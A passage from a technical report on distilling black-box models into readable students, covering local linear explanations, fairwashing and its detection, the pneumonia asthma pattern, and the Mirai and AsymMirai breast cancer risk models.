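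This limits what the linear model can tell people. Suppose Nadia's bank uses local distillation, and her model adds half a percentage point of risk for every percentage point of her credit limit that she uses. She cuts her use from 80% to 40% and expects her predicted risk to fall by 20 points. When she applies again, though, the teacher gives a different prediction, so the bank compares her with different borrowers and fits a different model. Because the weights $\beta$ themselves depend on $x$, the effect of a small change in input $j$ is

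$$\beta_j + \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial \beta_k}{\partial x_j},$$

and Nadia can see only the first term. A tree would tell her exactly what would happen after any change.

Craig and colleagues' own simulations show that a local weight can also be a poor estimate of an input's real effect. They generated data from the rule

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + (2 + x_1 - x_2)\,x_3 + \text{noise},$$

in which the true effect of $x_3$ is $2 + x_1 - x_2$ and so differs from case to case. Across cases, the fitted weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$ followed their true effects fairly well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.79. For $x_3$ the correlation was only 0.14 to 0.34. Cases with very different values of $x_1 - x_2$ can have the same predicted outcome, so the method treats them as similar and returns roughly the average effect of $x_3$ among them.

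Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, give the teacher an even larger role. They fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they find up to 400 training cases with similar internal representations in the foundation model, and fit a second linear model to correct the first one's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. Over 386 tests, the method's accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points below the foundation model's.

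On ten of the datasets, the shared linear model alone was 76.1% accurate, and the correction raised this to 89.9%. Once fitted, the shared model can be used without the black-box teacher, but the correction still requires it, so the method is competitive largely because it keeps the black box.

Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a weight of zero doesn't make the prediction independent of that input, because the input may still affect which cases count as similar. A faster version of their method fits a set of linear models in advance and uses the foundation model to blend them for each new case. For 44% of the real cases they examined, every weight in the blended model for the predicted class was zero. A reader would see a prediction that appears to depend on nothing, although it depends on how the foundation model blended the linear models.

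In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) show users past cases instead of weights on inputs. They replace a foundation model's last layer with a weighted average of the training labels, in which cases closer in the network's internal representation count for more. On 55 datasets, this performed about as well as existing foundation models. A doctor could look up the patients behind a prediction and judge whether they resemble the new patient. The doctor still couldn't know why the network placed them close together, because Miftachov and colleagues deliberately keep the complexity in that representation.

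The problem becomes more serious if the teacher uses information that the student doesn't. Craig and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a teacher that reads images or text could guide a linear model based on a few clinical measurements. In lending, it could hide the reason for a refusal. If the bank's teacher used applicants' neighbourhoods and the linear model didn't, neighbourhood could determine who counts as similar to Nadia without appearing in her model. A notice based only on the linear model's weights would then arguably omit a factor the bank had considered, which American law doesn't allow if that factor was one of the principal reasons for the refusal.

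The same method looks much more attractive for research. Craig and colleagues applied it to 536 breast tumours, predicting the activity of the gene BRCA1 from 17,322 other genes. The local models were as accurate as the teacher and had 22% less squared error than the global linear model. They also revealed groups of patients whose models used different genes, including two reported tumour suppressors that the global model left out. A typical local model used 94 genes, of which only about 15 were stable, so these results are leads for biologists to test rather than explanations a patient could use.

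### Leaving some cases to the black box

An interpretable model can also replace a black box for some cases, with the black box openly kept for the rest. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) start with a trained black box, mainly for images, and train a selector to pick out cases that an interpretable model can handle. This model, called an expert, predicts the black box's output using logical rules about recognisable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A flexible network called the residual handles the remaining cases. The researchers then add experts one at a time to take over some of the residual's cases, until the experts cover the desired share of cases.

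If three experts cover 850 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, the residual handles the other 150. Each of the 850 can see the rule that produced their prediction. The other 150 get no explanation, but the clinic can tell them so. However, the residual tends to get the harder cases, where patients may have the most reason to question the result. The selector is also a trained model, so a patient may not be able to find out why their case went to the residual.

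Keeping the residual makes sense only if it predicts those 150 outcomes better than a readable model would. The clinic could test this by training a small tree on the true outcomes and comparing the two on new patients whom the selector sends to the residual. If the tree did as well, the clinic could use the tree for those patients and switch off the residual.

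## Students chosen to make an unfair model look fair

The students described so far were built to be accurate or faithful, but a company accused of discrimination may want one that makes its black box look fair. If many small models imitate the black box about equally well, the company can publish the one that looks fairest and keep using the black box. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as creating the false impression that a model respects an ethical value such as fairness.

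### Searching for a fair-looking student

They imagine a group of people who complain about a black box's decisions and demand an explanation. The company answers with a rule list trained to imitate those decisions. To measure unfairness, Aïvodji and colleagues use demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get a "yes":

$$\text{unfairness} = |P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group 2})|.$$

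If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, its unfairness is the difference, 0.15. This measure ignores whether the decisions were correct. The measure ProPublica emphasised in the COMPAS dispute took that into account by comparing only people who had no new arrest.

The search adapts CORELS, the algorithm that found the three-rule list for re-arrest. It looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

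$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement with the black box} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary imitation. At $\beta = 0.5$, the search accepts a loss of one percentage point in fidelity if unfairness falls by more than one point. Once the program has found the best list, it excludes one of that list's conditions and searches again, repeating this until it has 50 different lists for the company to choose from.

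Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on random forests. They considered only rule lists at most half as unfair as the forest and picked the one that agreed with it most often. On census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the forest's unfairness between men and women was 0.13. The chosen list's was 0.058, and it agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. On ProPublica's re-arrest data, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list agreed with the forest on only 74.8% of defendants, which is too few to fool a careful auditor.

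Explanations of single decisions are easier to manipulate. The census data included 2,634 women whom the forest put in the lower income group and whose most similar cases showed a gap between men and women. For every one of them, the program found a rule list that showed no gap among those similar cases and gave her the same prediction as the forest, so she would see no mismatch between the explanation and the decision.

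### Larger tests

The follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021), covered four datasets: the census data, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, COMPAS and Taiwanese credit card defaults. The teachers were neural networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted ensemble, and the students were logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees. The paper used four measures of fairness, including one based, like ProPublica's, on wrongful "yes" predictions.

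Logistic regression students could show less than half the teacher's unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit cards. These figures are for the people whose decisions the student was fitted to explain. The credit card result is less alarming because the teachers' unfairness there was at most 0.04. On COMPAS, where the teachers' rates of "yes" predictions differed by 24 to 28 percentage points between black and white defendants, hiding half of the gap reduced fidelity much more.

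The students reached a similar balance of fidelity and unfairness on people they were not fitted to, and only a fraction of them lost much fidelity. They also carried over to other black boxes in many, though not all, combinations of models and fairness measures. One student of a neural network trained on the census data matched its teacher on 95% of cases and three other models on 93% to 95%. The students probably carried over because models trained on the same data mostly make the same predictions. A company could therefore update its black box and keep publishing the old student.

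### How an average hides the damage

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Its black box approves 10% of the minority and 60% of everyone else. The bank publishes a student that makes the same decision as the black box for 95% of applicants. The other 50 are all minority applicants whom the black box refused and the student would approve.

| | Applicants | Black box approves | Student approves | Fidelity |
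|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 100 | 10 | 60 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 540 | 540 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 600 | 95% |

The student approves 60% of both groups, so its predictions don't show the 50-point gap in the bank's decisions. For minority applicants, its predictions match those decisions only half the time. In general, if all the disagreements fall in a group that makes up a share $q$ of the applicants, they can change the gap by as much as $(1-F)/q$, which here is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, or 50 points. This limit rises as $q$ falls, so a student with the same fidelity can hide more unfairness when the group is smaller.

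*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version. Each case scores +1 if only the student predicts yes, −1 if only the teacher does, and 0 if they agree. The gap changes by the difference between the two groups' average scores, which are 0.5 and 0 in this example. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a student can also get many of the teacher's decisions about a group wrong without changing the group's approval rate.

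Fidelity can differ between groups even when nobody intends it. Balagopalan and colleagues trained ordinary surrogates on four datasets and compared each group's fidelity with the average. The largest shortfalls were for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's fidelity was 21.4 points below average for the racial group with the worst explanations. The largest shortfall for a surrogate of the whole model was 13.5 points, from an additive model. On re-arrest data, no surrogate of the whole model fell more than a point below average for either group. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest. Giving each group equal weight in training sometimes reduced the difference, but in at least one case made it much larger.

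### Equally faithful students with different reasons

An honest company also has to choose among students. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes "explanation multiplicity", where several explanations of the same case seem equally plausible, from "fairness multiplicity", where models that perform similarly meet a fairness criterion to different degrees. Fairwashing exploits fairness multiplicity, but explanation multiplicity is a problem for anyone who wants to know the black box's reasons.

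Chance alone can determine which explanation people see. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, trained one random forest on mammogram data, kept it fixed, and fitted a small decision tree to it 100 times, each time using 1,000 newly generated cases labelled by the forest. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same positions. The most common tree appeared only 44% of the time. Some of the others differed trivially, such as by testing a different age bracket near the bottom, but others started with a different feature of the tumour. On a second breast cancer dataset, with 30 measurements to choose from, the most common tree appeared 11% of the time.

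More cases can fix this. If the best student's average loss is lower than a rival's by $d$, and that difference has variance $\sigma^2$ from case to case, then the number of cases needed to make the same choice again with probability $1-\alpha$ is about

$$n = \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a 5% chance of a different choice. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $d = 0.01$, that is about 13,500 cases, and halving $d$ quadruples it. Zhou and colleagues let their program generate up to 100,000 cases, and the commonest trees then appeared 100% and 94% of the time.

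This makes the student reproducible but doesn't make its explanation correct, since other students may imitate the forest almost as well. The method also takes the forest as given, and a forest trained on different patients might lead to a different tree.

### How readers react to a faithful but misleading student

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether the choice of student affects what people believe. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and shouldn't use. The participants most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the other two, and trained three readable students of it. Then 41 of the participants each saw either the model's own rules or one of the three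 students, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Student using all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Student using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Student using only jail and failures to appear | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The versions had almost the same fidelity, and the participants' comments confirm that they were mainly looking for race and gender. They had also been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

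These students mislead in a different way from the bank's. A student that matches the black box on every recorded applicant must have the same gap in approval rates, so nobody can use it to hide the gap among those applicants. Someone could still use it to hide the black box's reasons, as the clinic's postcode student showed. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for a prohibited feature that is perfectly correlated with an acceptable one.

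### Checking a published student

The simplest defence against a hidden gap is to measure the black box's fairness directly. Checking demographic parity requires only the black box's decisions and each person's group, so an auditor who has both can calculate the bank's 50-point gap without the student. This is harder if the bank doesn't record race, or if the auditor sees only the student.

Reporting fidelity by group would also have exposed the bank, but it can miss other cases. Suppose a black box approves 200 of the 500 people in one group and 300 of the 500 in another. A student makes the same decisions, except that it approves 50 more people in the first group and refuses 50 more in the second. It approves 250 in each group, so the gap is gone, yet its fidelity is 90% for both.

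In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues therefore separate the disagreements by direction. In this example, the black box refused 300 people in the first group, and the student approves 50 of them. In the second group, the student approves nobody whom the black box refused. Their method, FRAUD-Detect, combines such differences between the groups into one number and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. It needs only the two models' outputs and the group labels, so the company can keep its black box secret.

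The threshold is hard to set, because honest students usually understate unfairness too. Say a student approves a share $T$ of the people the black box approves and a share $E$ of those it refuses, and that both shares are the same in each group. The student's gap is then

$$(T - E) \times \text{the black box's gap}.$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $E = 0.1$, a 20-point gap shrinks to 16 points even when the company is honest. Making the detector's threshold lenient enough to avoid flagging honest companies also lets dishonest ones pass. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the case of a company that knows about the detector and designs its student to pass. For a black box trained on the COMPAS data with a gap of 21.4 points, a student with no gap passed at a threshold of 0.2. At the stricter threshold of 0.1, the fairest faithful student that passed had a gap of 10.7 points, which is an improvement but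 still hides half of the unfairness.

Auditors can also choose the test cases themselves, since a company that supplies the data can tamper with them. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies ways to alter an audit dataset so that it appears fair, along with statistical tests for detecting this. But fresh cases alone won't expose most fairwashed students, which also do well on new people. The cases should also be realistic. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial cases, and a company can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on cases that look artificial. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates an attack of this kind to test whether explanations can be used to tell such models apart.

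Access to the black box allows stronger checks. An auditor can change only an applicant's race and see whether the prediction changes, or fit many students and see how much their unfairness varies. The 2021 follow-up took the second approach and found a wider range on the census data than on COMPAS, which is consistent with fairwashing having been easier on the census data. If the published student is at the fair end of a wide range, the auditor has good reason to ask how the company chose it, but not proof of bad faith.

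*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors could rarely detect when a company had selected a convenient counterfactual, even with access to the whole procedure. In one example, a woman is refused a loan, and the counterfactual with the fewest changes is that she would have got it with a higher income and a different gender. If the lender minimizes the size of the changes instead, the counterfactual changes her income, job contract and age but not her gender. Both rules are reasonable, and a lender can look at the results before announcing which one it uses.

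Hinns and colleagues did not test students that imitate a whole model, but a company choosing a student has similar freedom over its form, size and training cases. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect manipulation afterwards. For students, a regulator could fix the form, size and training cases before the company sees any results. That would stop the company from picking a student because it makes the model look fair, although the resulting student could still give the wrong reasons for the model's decisions.

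### If the student makes the decisions

An auditor could also ask the bank to replace the black box with the student it published. The 50 minority applicants would then get their loans, and the approval rates would be equal. The fairness measured on the student would then apply to the bank's actual decisions, at least for those applicants and by that measure. If the bank refused, it would have to explain why it uses the student to defend its decisions but not to make them. It may have a legitimate reason, such as the student being less accurate, but it would have to show this.

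The instability of students also matters less when they replace the teacher. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, point out that a replacement tree can reasonably serve as the explanation of its own predictions, even if chance partly determined its structure. A tree meant to reveal something about the teacher, however, has to be reproducible. One of their trees imitates a random forest that diagnoses severe depression from 88 questions. With the tree, a patient answers at most five questions, and the result agrees with the forest's 90% of the time. A clinic that used the tree could truthfully tell patients which answers led to the result, though another sample might have produced a tree with different questions.

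However, neither the tree's 90% nor the bank's 95% measures accuracy. If 40 of the 50 extra borrowers would repay, the student is three points more accurate than the black box, but if only ten would, it is three points less accurate. On the re-arrest data, the forest was 65.9% accurate on the people concerned, and the fairwashed rule list's fidelity was 74.8%. By the inequality from the first section, the list could be anywhere from 41% to 91% accurate, which is too wide a range to be useful.

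Past loans may not settle the matter either, because the bank refused all 50 of these applicants and has no record of whether they would have repaid. It would have to lend to some people like them and see whether they repay. It should also check other measures of fairness, because it could approve both groups at the same rate and still refuse creditworthy people more often in one group than in the other.

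## Two medical models: pneumonia risk and breast cancer risk

Hospital records have the same kind of gap as the bank's loan records. They show what happened to patients under the treatment their doctors chose, but not what would have happened under a different one. A model can predict the recorded outcomes accurately and still be dangerous to act on, and a student that imitates such a model well will be dangerous in the same way.

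### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent asthmatic patients home without that treatment.

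The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. On one dataset, the neural network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second dataset, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative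 weight, which someone could change to zero or a positive number.

### Seeing and editing the pattern

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a more accurate kind of readable model. The dataset recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their additive model has a separate graph for each fact, and its fuller version adds ten graphs for pairs of facts. It is the same kind of model as the explainable boosting machines discussed under credit scoring. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

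| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The table doesn't include the old neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with the best additive model. So on this dataset, the project could have matched the network's accuracy with a model that doctors could read.

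The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, which is visible in its asthma graph. Each graph contributes a score, and the model converts the total $s$ into a probability of death, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a patient's total is −2.5, including −0.3 from asthma. The predicted risk is 7.6%. If a doctor deletes the asthma graph, the total rises to −2.2 and the risk to 10.0%. If the doctor instead redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.5, the risk is 15.4%. Neither edit changes the rest of the model.

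The graphs also showed two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because such patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. These patterns support the researchers' decision in the 1990s better than the asthma rule does, because fixing the network's asthma problem would not have removed them. Another graph showed that the heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered every rate from 40 to 120 as "normal".

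Editing can be difficult, however. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations, and that removing a fact and retraining the model would change the graphs of related facts. If asthma were removed, for example, the graph for wheezing might take over part of its effect. The doctor also can't work out from the records how high to draw the new asthma graph, because they contain too little information about asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Withholding the care to find out would be unethical, so the doctor has to rely on medical knowledge.

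A model's readability also depends on its size. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmissions that uses 3,956 facts about each patient and has 4,456 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 is almost identical to that of boosted trees, and a doctor can look up the few terms that matter most for one patient. But nobody is likely to check thousands of graphs for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

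### A student of the pneumonia network

If the project had distilled its neural network into an additive model, a student that was faithful for asthmatic patients would have predicted too low a risk for them, as the network did, but its asthma graph would have shown the problem. The researchers had only indirect evidence about the network, because the rules were learned from the same data, not from the network's outputs, and models trained on the same data can rely on different facts. A student trained on those outputs would have been better evidence. Changing only the asthma entry in some patients' records and rerunning the network would have been better still, but someone has to suspect asthma before trying that. Researchers can look through a student's 46 graphs to find what to test.

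A student could have high average fidelity and still fail to reveal the problem. If few patients had asthma, all the disagreements between the student and the black box could be among them. A small decision tree might well leave asthma out because it has only a few splits.

Once a doctor repairs the student, it is no longer faithful to the network, because their predictions for asthmatic patients now differ. If the student is replacing the network, that difference is the purpose of the repair. But if the hospital keeps using the network and presents the repaired student as an explanation of it, doctors will think the asthma problem is gone while the network continues to underestimate the risk. The student would then hide a fault much as a fairwashed one does, even if nobody intended it.

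The repaired model might also score worse on the usual tests. The asthmatic patients in the test data had received intensive care too, so a model that gave them a higher risk would probably predict their recorded outcomes less accurately. A hospital that compared the two versions by fidelity or by AUC on old records could choose the unrepaired, dangerous one.

### Mirai and the mirrored images

The inputs for predicting pneumonia risk had names, but Mirai, a neural network from 2021, works from images. It uses the four X-rays of a screening mammogram, two of each breast, to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer within one to five years. Its first layers convert each X-ray into a grid of numbers, and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, combines the four grids into a prediction. The Hospitalist (2024) reported that even Mirai's creators conceded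 they did not know exactly how it reached its scores.

Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), with Rudin as one of the two senior authors, looked for an explanation in *AsymMirai*. They found a clue when they ran Mirai on datasets that had images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image in place of the missing breast, and every risk score came out low. They then took complete examinations and replaced one side with a mirror image of the other. Mirai again consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained abnormalities that called for medical follow-up.

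This test examines the teacher directly, as the engineer did by altering Nadia's loan application. It is good evidence that Mirai needs a difference between the breasts to predict a high risk, since a visible abnormality was not enough when it appeared on both sides. It is much weaker evidence about what Mirai does when the breasts differ, as they always do in practice, because Mirai might then also use the density or texture of the tissue. Perfectly symmetrical breasts are also unlike anything in ordinary screening data, and a network can behave oddly on unfamiliar images.

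### How AsymMirai works

Donnelly and colleagues built a simpler model around this clue. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's image-processing layers but replaces the transformer with a comparison of the left and right breast:

1. The image layers convert each X-ray into a grid, with a list of numbers for each location.
2. The model flips one breast's grid so that matching locations line up, then subtracts one grid from the other.
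3. At each location, it takes the largest differences in the surrounding area and combines them into one dissimilarity score.
4. It finds the highest score and marks that area, called the prediction window, with a red box on the X-ray.
5. It does this for the two views from above and the two views from the side, and averages the two highest scores.

In symbols, if $m_{h,w}$ is the list of largest differences around location $(h,w)$ and $W$ is a table of learned weights, the score for one pair of views and the final risk score are

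$$p = \max_{h,w} \lVert W m_{h,w} \rVert, \qquad R = \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{above}} + p_{\text{side}}).$$

The formula makes one limitation of the model obvious. If the two breasts give identical grids, every difference is zero, so the risk score is also zero, whatever the images contain.

AsymMirai is a student in a looser sense than the others in this report. It reuses part of Mirai's network, but according to *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), the original version learned from cancer diagnoses, not from Mirai's scores. The two models may therefore agree partly because they share image layers and predict the same disease. One could test how much of the agreement comes from comparing the two breasts by keeping the shared layers, replacing the comparison with another simple calculation, and checking whether the scores agree just as well.

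### How close the two models are

The study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, including the training data. The main comparison with Mirai used a separate group of patients, fewer of whom had enough follow-up for the longer-term predictions. Here, the AUC is the chance that a woman who develops cancer within the period gets a higher score than one who doesn't.

| | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
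|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16,314 | 8,408 | 5,419 |
| AsymMirai's AUC | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Mirai's AUC | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Mirai was significantly better than AsymMirai at every horizon in a direct test of the difference (p = 0.002 for one year and below 0.001 for the others). Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but the direct test is more informative because both models scored the same women. The gap is also fairly large compared with how much either model improves on guessing. At five years, Mirai's improvement is 0.21 and AsymMirai's is 0.16, about a quarter less.

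A correlation of 0.70 is far from high fidelity. A straight line predicting Mirai's scores from AsymMirai's would account for only about half of the variation ($0.70^2 = 0.49$). Part of the mismatch comes from AsymMirai's design, which gives each examination a single score for all five horizons, while Mirai gives five. Donnelly and colleagues accept that Mirai doesn't rely only on asymmetry, and that they can't explain its decision when the two models differ.

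Together with the mirrored images, this is good evidence that Mirai relies heavily on left-right differences. But it doesn't show that AsymMirai reliably explains Mirai's score for a particular woman. If a hospital kept using Mirai and showed AsymMirai's red box as the reason for a score, Mirai could easily have reached that score in another way.

### The 183 patients with an AUC of 0.92

AsymMirai predicted breast cancer risk much better among women for whom it marked nearly the same place at successive screenings. Donnelly and colleagues selected examinations in which the prediction window had moved by no more than 40% of its size since the previous examination. Among the 183 such patients with enough follow-up, the three-year AUC was 0.92.

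This result needs a lot of caution because only five of the 549 women with such examinations developed cancer, so the AUC of 0.92 rests on five cancers at most. With five, the AUC is the average of five numbers, each the share of healthy women who scored below one of the women with cancer. If one of the five had ranked at the bottom instead of the top, the AUC would have been 0.2 lower. The 40% limit also came from looking at how the AUC changed with the limit in the same data, which tends to inflate the AUC.

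These women were also unusual in that their cancer rate was 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the whole dataset, and most showed little change from one examination to the next. They may therefore be easier to rank, so comparing their 0.92 with Mirai's 0.72 for all women would be misleading. A fair comparison would run both models on the same 183 patients. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) already uses the 40% limit in a newer risk model, which gives more weight to a suspicious area that stays in place, although it would be better to confirm the limit on other patients first.

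### What stays opaque

A radiologist can follow AsymMirai's calculation only from the subtraction onwards. The red box shows where the two grids differ most, but the numbers in the grids come from Mirai's image layers, and nobody can tell what they stand for. The difference might reflect a lump, denser tissue or the way the technician positioned the breast. Rudin's survey classifies similar image networks as interpretable, including the bird classifier that compares parts of pictures. These networks are clearly easier to understand than Mirai, but much harder to understand than a points score.

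The shared layers can also pass on the teacher's weaknesses. At three years, Mirai's AUC was 0.77 for white women and 0.69 for African American women, while AsymMirai's was 0.73 and 0.63. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to Mirai's image layers, since African American patients supplied less than 4% of Mirai's training data. If they are right, this is an inherited error like the asthma pattern, but finding it required comparing results for different groups, because reading the model wouldn't reveal it.

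Researchers are still trying to find out what the image layers detect. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) says the patterns that models like Mirai learn are unknown, and searches for those that recur across many patients' images. Ghosh and colleagues replaced Mirai's image layers with a network trained on mammograms and radiologists' reports, then linked parts of that network to sentences in the reports. Both approaches add post-hoc explanations to an opaque network, so Rudin's questions about faithfulness apply to them too.

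### Lost accuracy and visible mistakes

The best argument for accepting AsymMirai's lower accuracy is that a radiologist can sometimes see that it has made a mistake. RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* (2024) includes three examples of women who did not develop cancer but received moderate or high scores:

- A 60-year-old had implants in both breasts, but one view left out the implant on the right.
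- A 73-year-old was badly positioned for one of the X-rays.
- A 65-year-old had harmless calcium deposits in both breasts.

In each case, the red box let a radiologist see what had misled the readable model. Mirai, the black box, correctly gave the first woman a low score. It also overestimated the other two women's risk, ranking them at the 84th and 95th percentiles, but its output didn't show why.

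Three examples can't show how often this would happen, but the AUCs give some idea of how often it would need to. At five years, AsymMirai ranks 34 of every 100 pairs of women wrongly, compared with 29 for Mirai. To match Mirai, radiologists would have to correct about one in seven of AsymMirai's wrong rankings without spoiling any correct ones. At one year, they would have to correct nearly one in four. That doesn't seem impossible, but testing it would require an experiment in which radiologists work with each model. The heat-map study described earlier gives some reason for optimism, although other studies found that explanations made people no better at catching errors.

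The boxes are also more useful for false alarms than for missed cancers. When a score is too high, the radiologist can look at the marked area and find an implant there. When the score is too low, the box marks the largest difference the model found, which may be far from the tissue that should have raised the score.

Some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a new version of AsymMirai with their own image layers on a mixture of cancer diagnoses and Mirai's scores, which makes it a distilled student in the usual sense. On patients from Boston, its AUC was about 26% to 36% higher than the original's. The comparison favours the new version, which had trained on other patients from the same source. But since an AUC can't exceed 1, an improvement of that size means the original scored below 0.8 at every horizon, on data where Mirai reached 0.87. The original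 seems to have transferred to new patients much less well than Mirai did.

### Tests and clinical use up to 2026

Researchers have tested Mirai in many countries, with uneven results. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives concordance indices, a measure similar to the AUC, of 0.76 to 0.81 in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found only 0.63 among Mexican women. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran Mirai and three commercial models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72, but the paper anonymizes the results by model. The models often flagged different women, and many of the cancers they caught were flagged by only one model.

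Some of Mirai's best figures probably reflect cancers that were already present at the mammogram. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) tested Mirai on 20,187 Swedish examinations. Its AUC was 0.88 when they included cancers found at the screening itself, but 0.76 for cancers that appeared between screenings. The one-year results for Mirai and AsymMirai above have the same problem, so the five-year results better show how well the models predict future disease.

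The Swedish study also offers some evidence that a more structured model need not be less accurate. Transpara Risk, a commercial model, combines separate scores for suspicious areas, breast texture and breast density, so a doctor could in principle see which of them raised a woman's risk. The scores themselves come from AI models, so this is another partly readable design. Transpara Risk's AUC for cancers found between screenings was 0.81, clearly better than Mirai's 0.76.

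The published evidence for AsymMirai comes from stored images. In 2024, AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 5-year breast cancer risk from mammogram data* reported that Donnelly still regarded validating the results as future work. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) gives some independent support to the idea behind AsymMirai, though not to the model itself. It used a model that estimates a woman's age from each breast separately and found larger differences between the two estimates in women who later developed cancer.

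Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used Mirai to guide care at a San Francisco hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. Mirai scored 4,145 screening mammograms and flagged 525 women as high-risk. On certain days, the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading of their mammogram and, if necessary, further imaging the same day. Of the 100 who accepted, six had cancer. Those six waited a median of 5.6 days for a biopsy, compared with 73.6 days for flagged women with cancer who came on other days. The hospital chose the days according to staff availability, not at random, but scheduling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

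The radiologists knew that these women had been prioritised, but Chung and colleagues gave them no scores or heat maps, so that Mirai would not influence how they read the images. This seems a reasonable use of a black box. Mirai determined only whose mammogram came first, and a radiologist read every mammogram, including those of the eight women with cancer whom Mirai failed to flag. One of AsymMirai's authors told The Hospitalist that such models might eventually let women at very low risk skip an annual examination. That would be much riskier, because a woman wrongly rated as very low risk would miss the mammogram that might reveal the mistake.

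## Language models: explaining a trained model or building a readable one

Text, like a mammogram, has no named columns for a rule list to use. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and no short rule list could do that for ordinary prose. Distilling a large language model doesn't help by itself, because the student is usually a smaller language model that is no easier to read.

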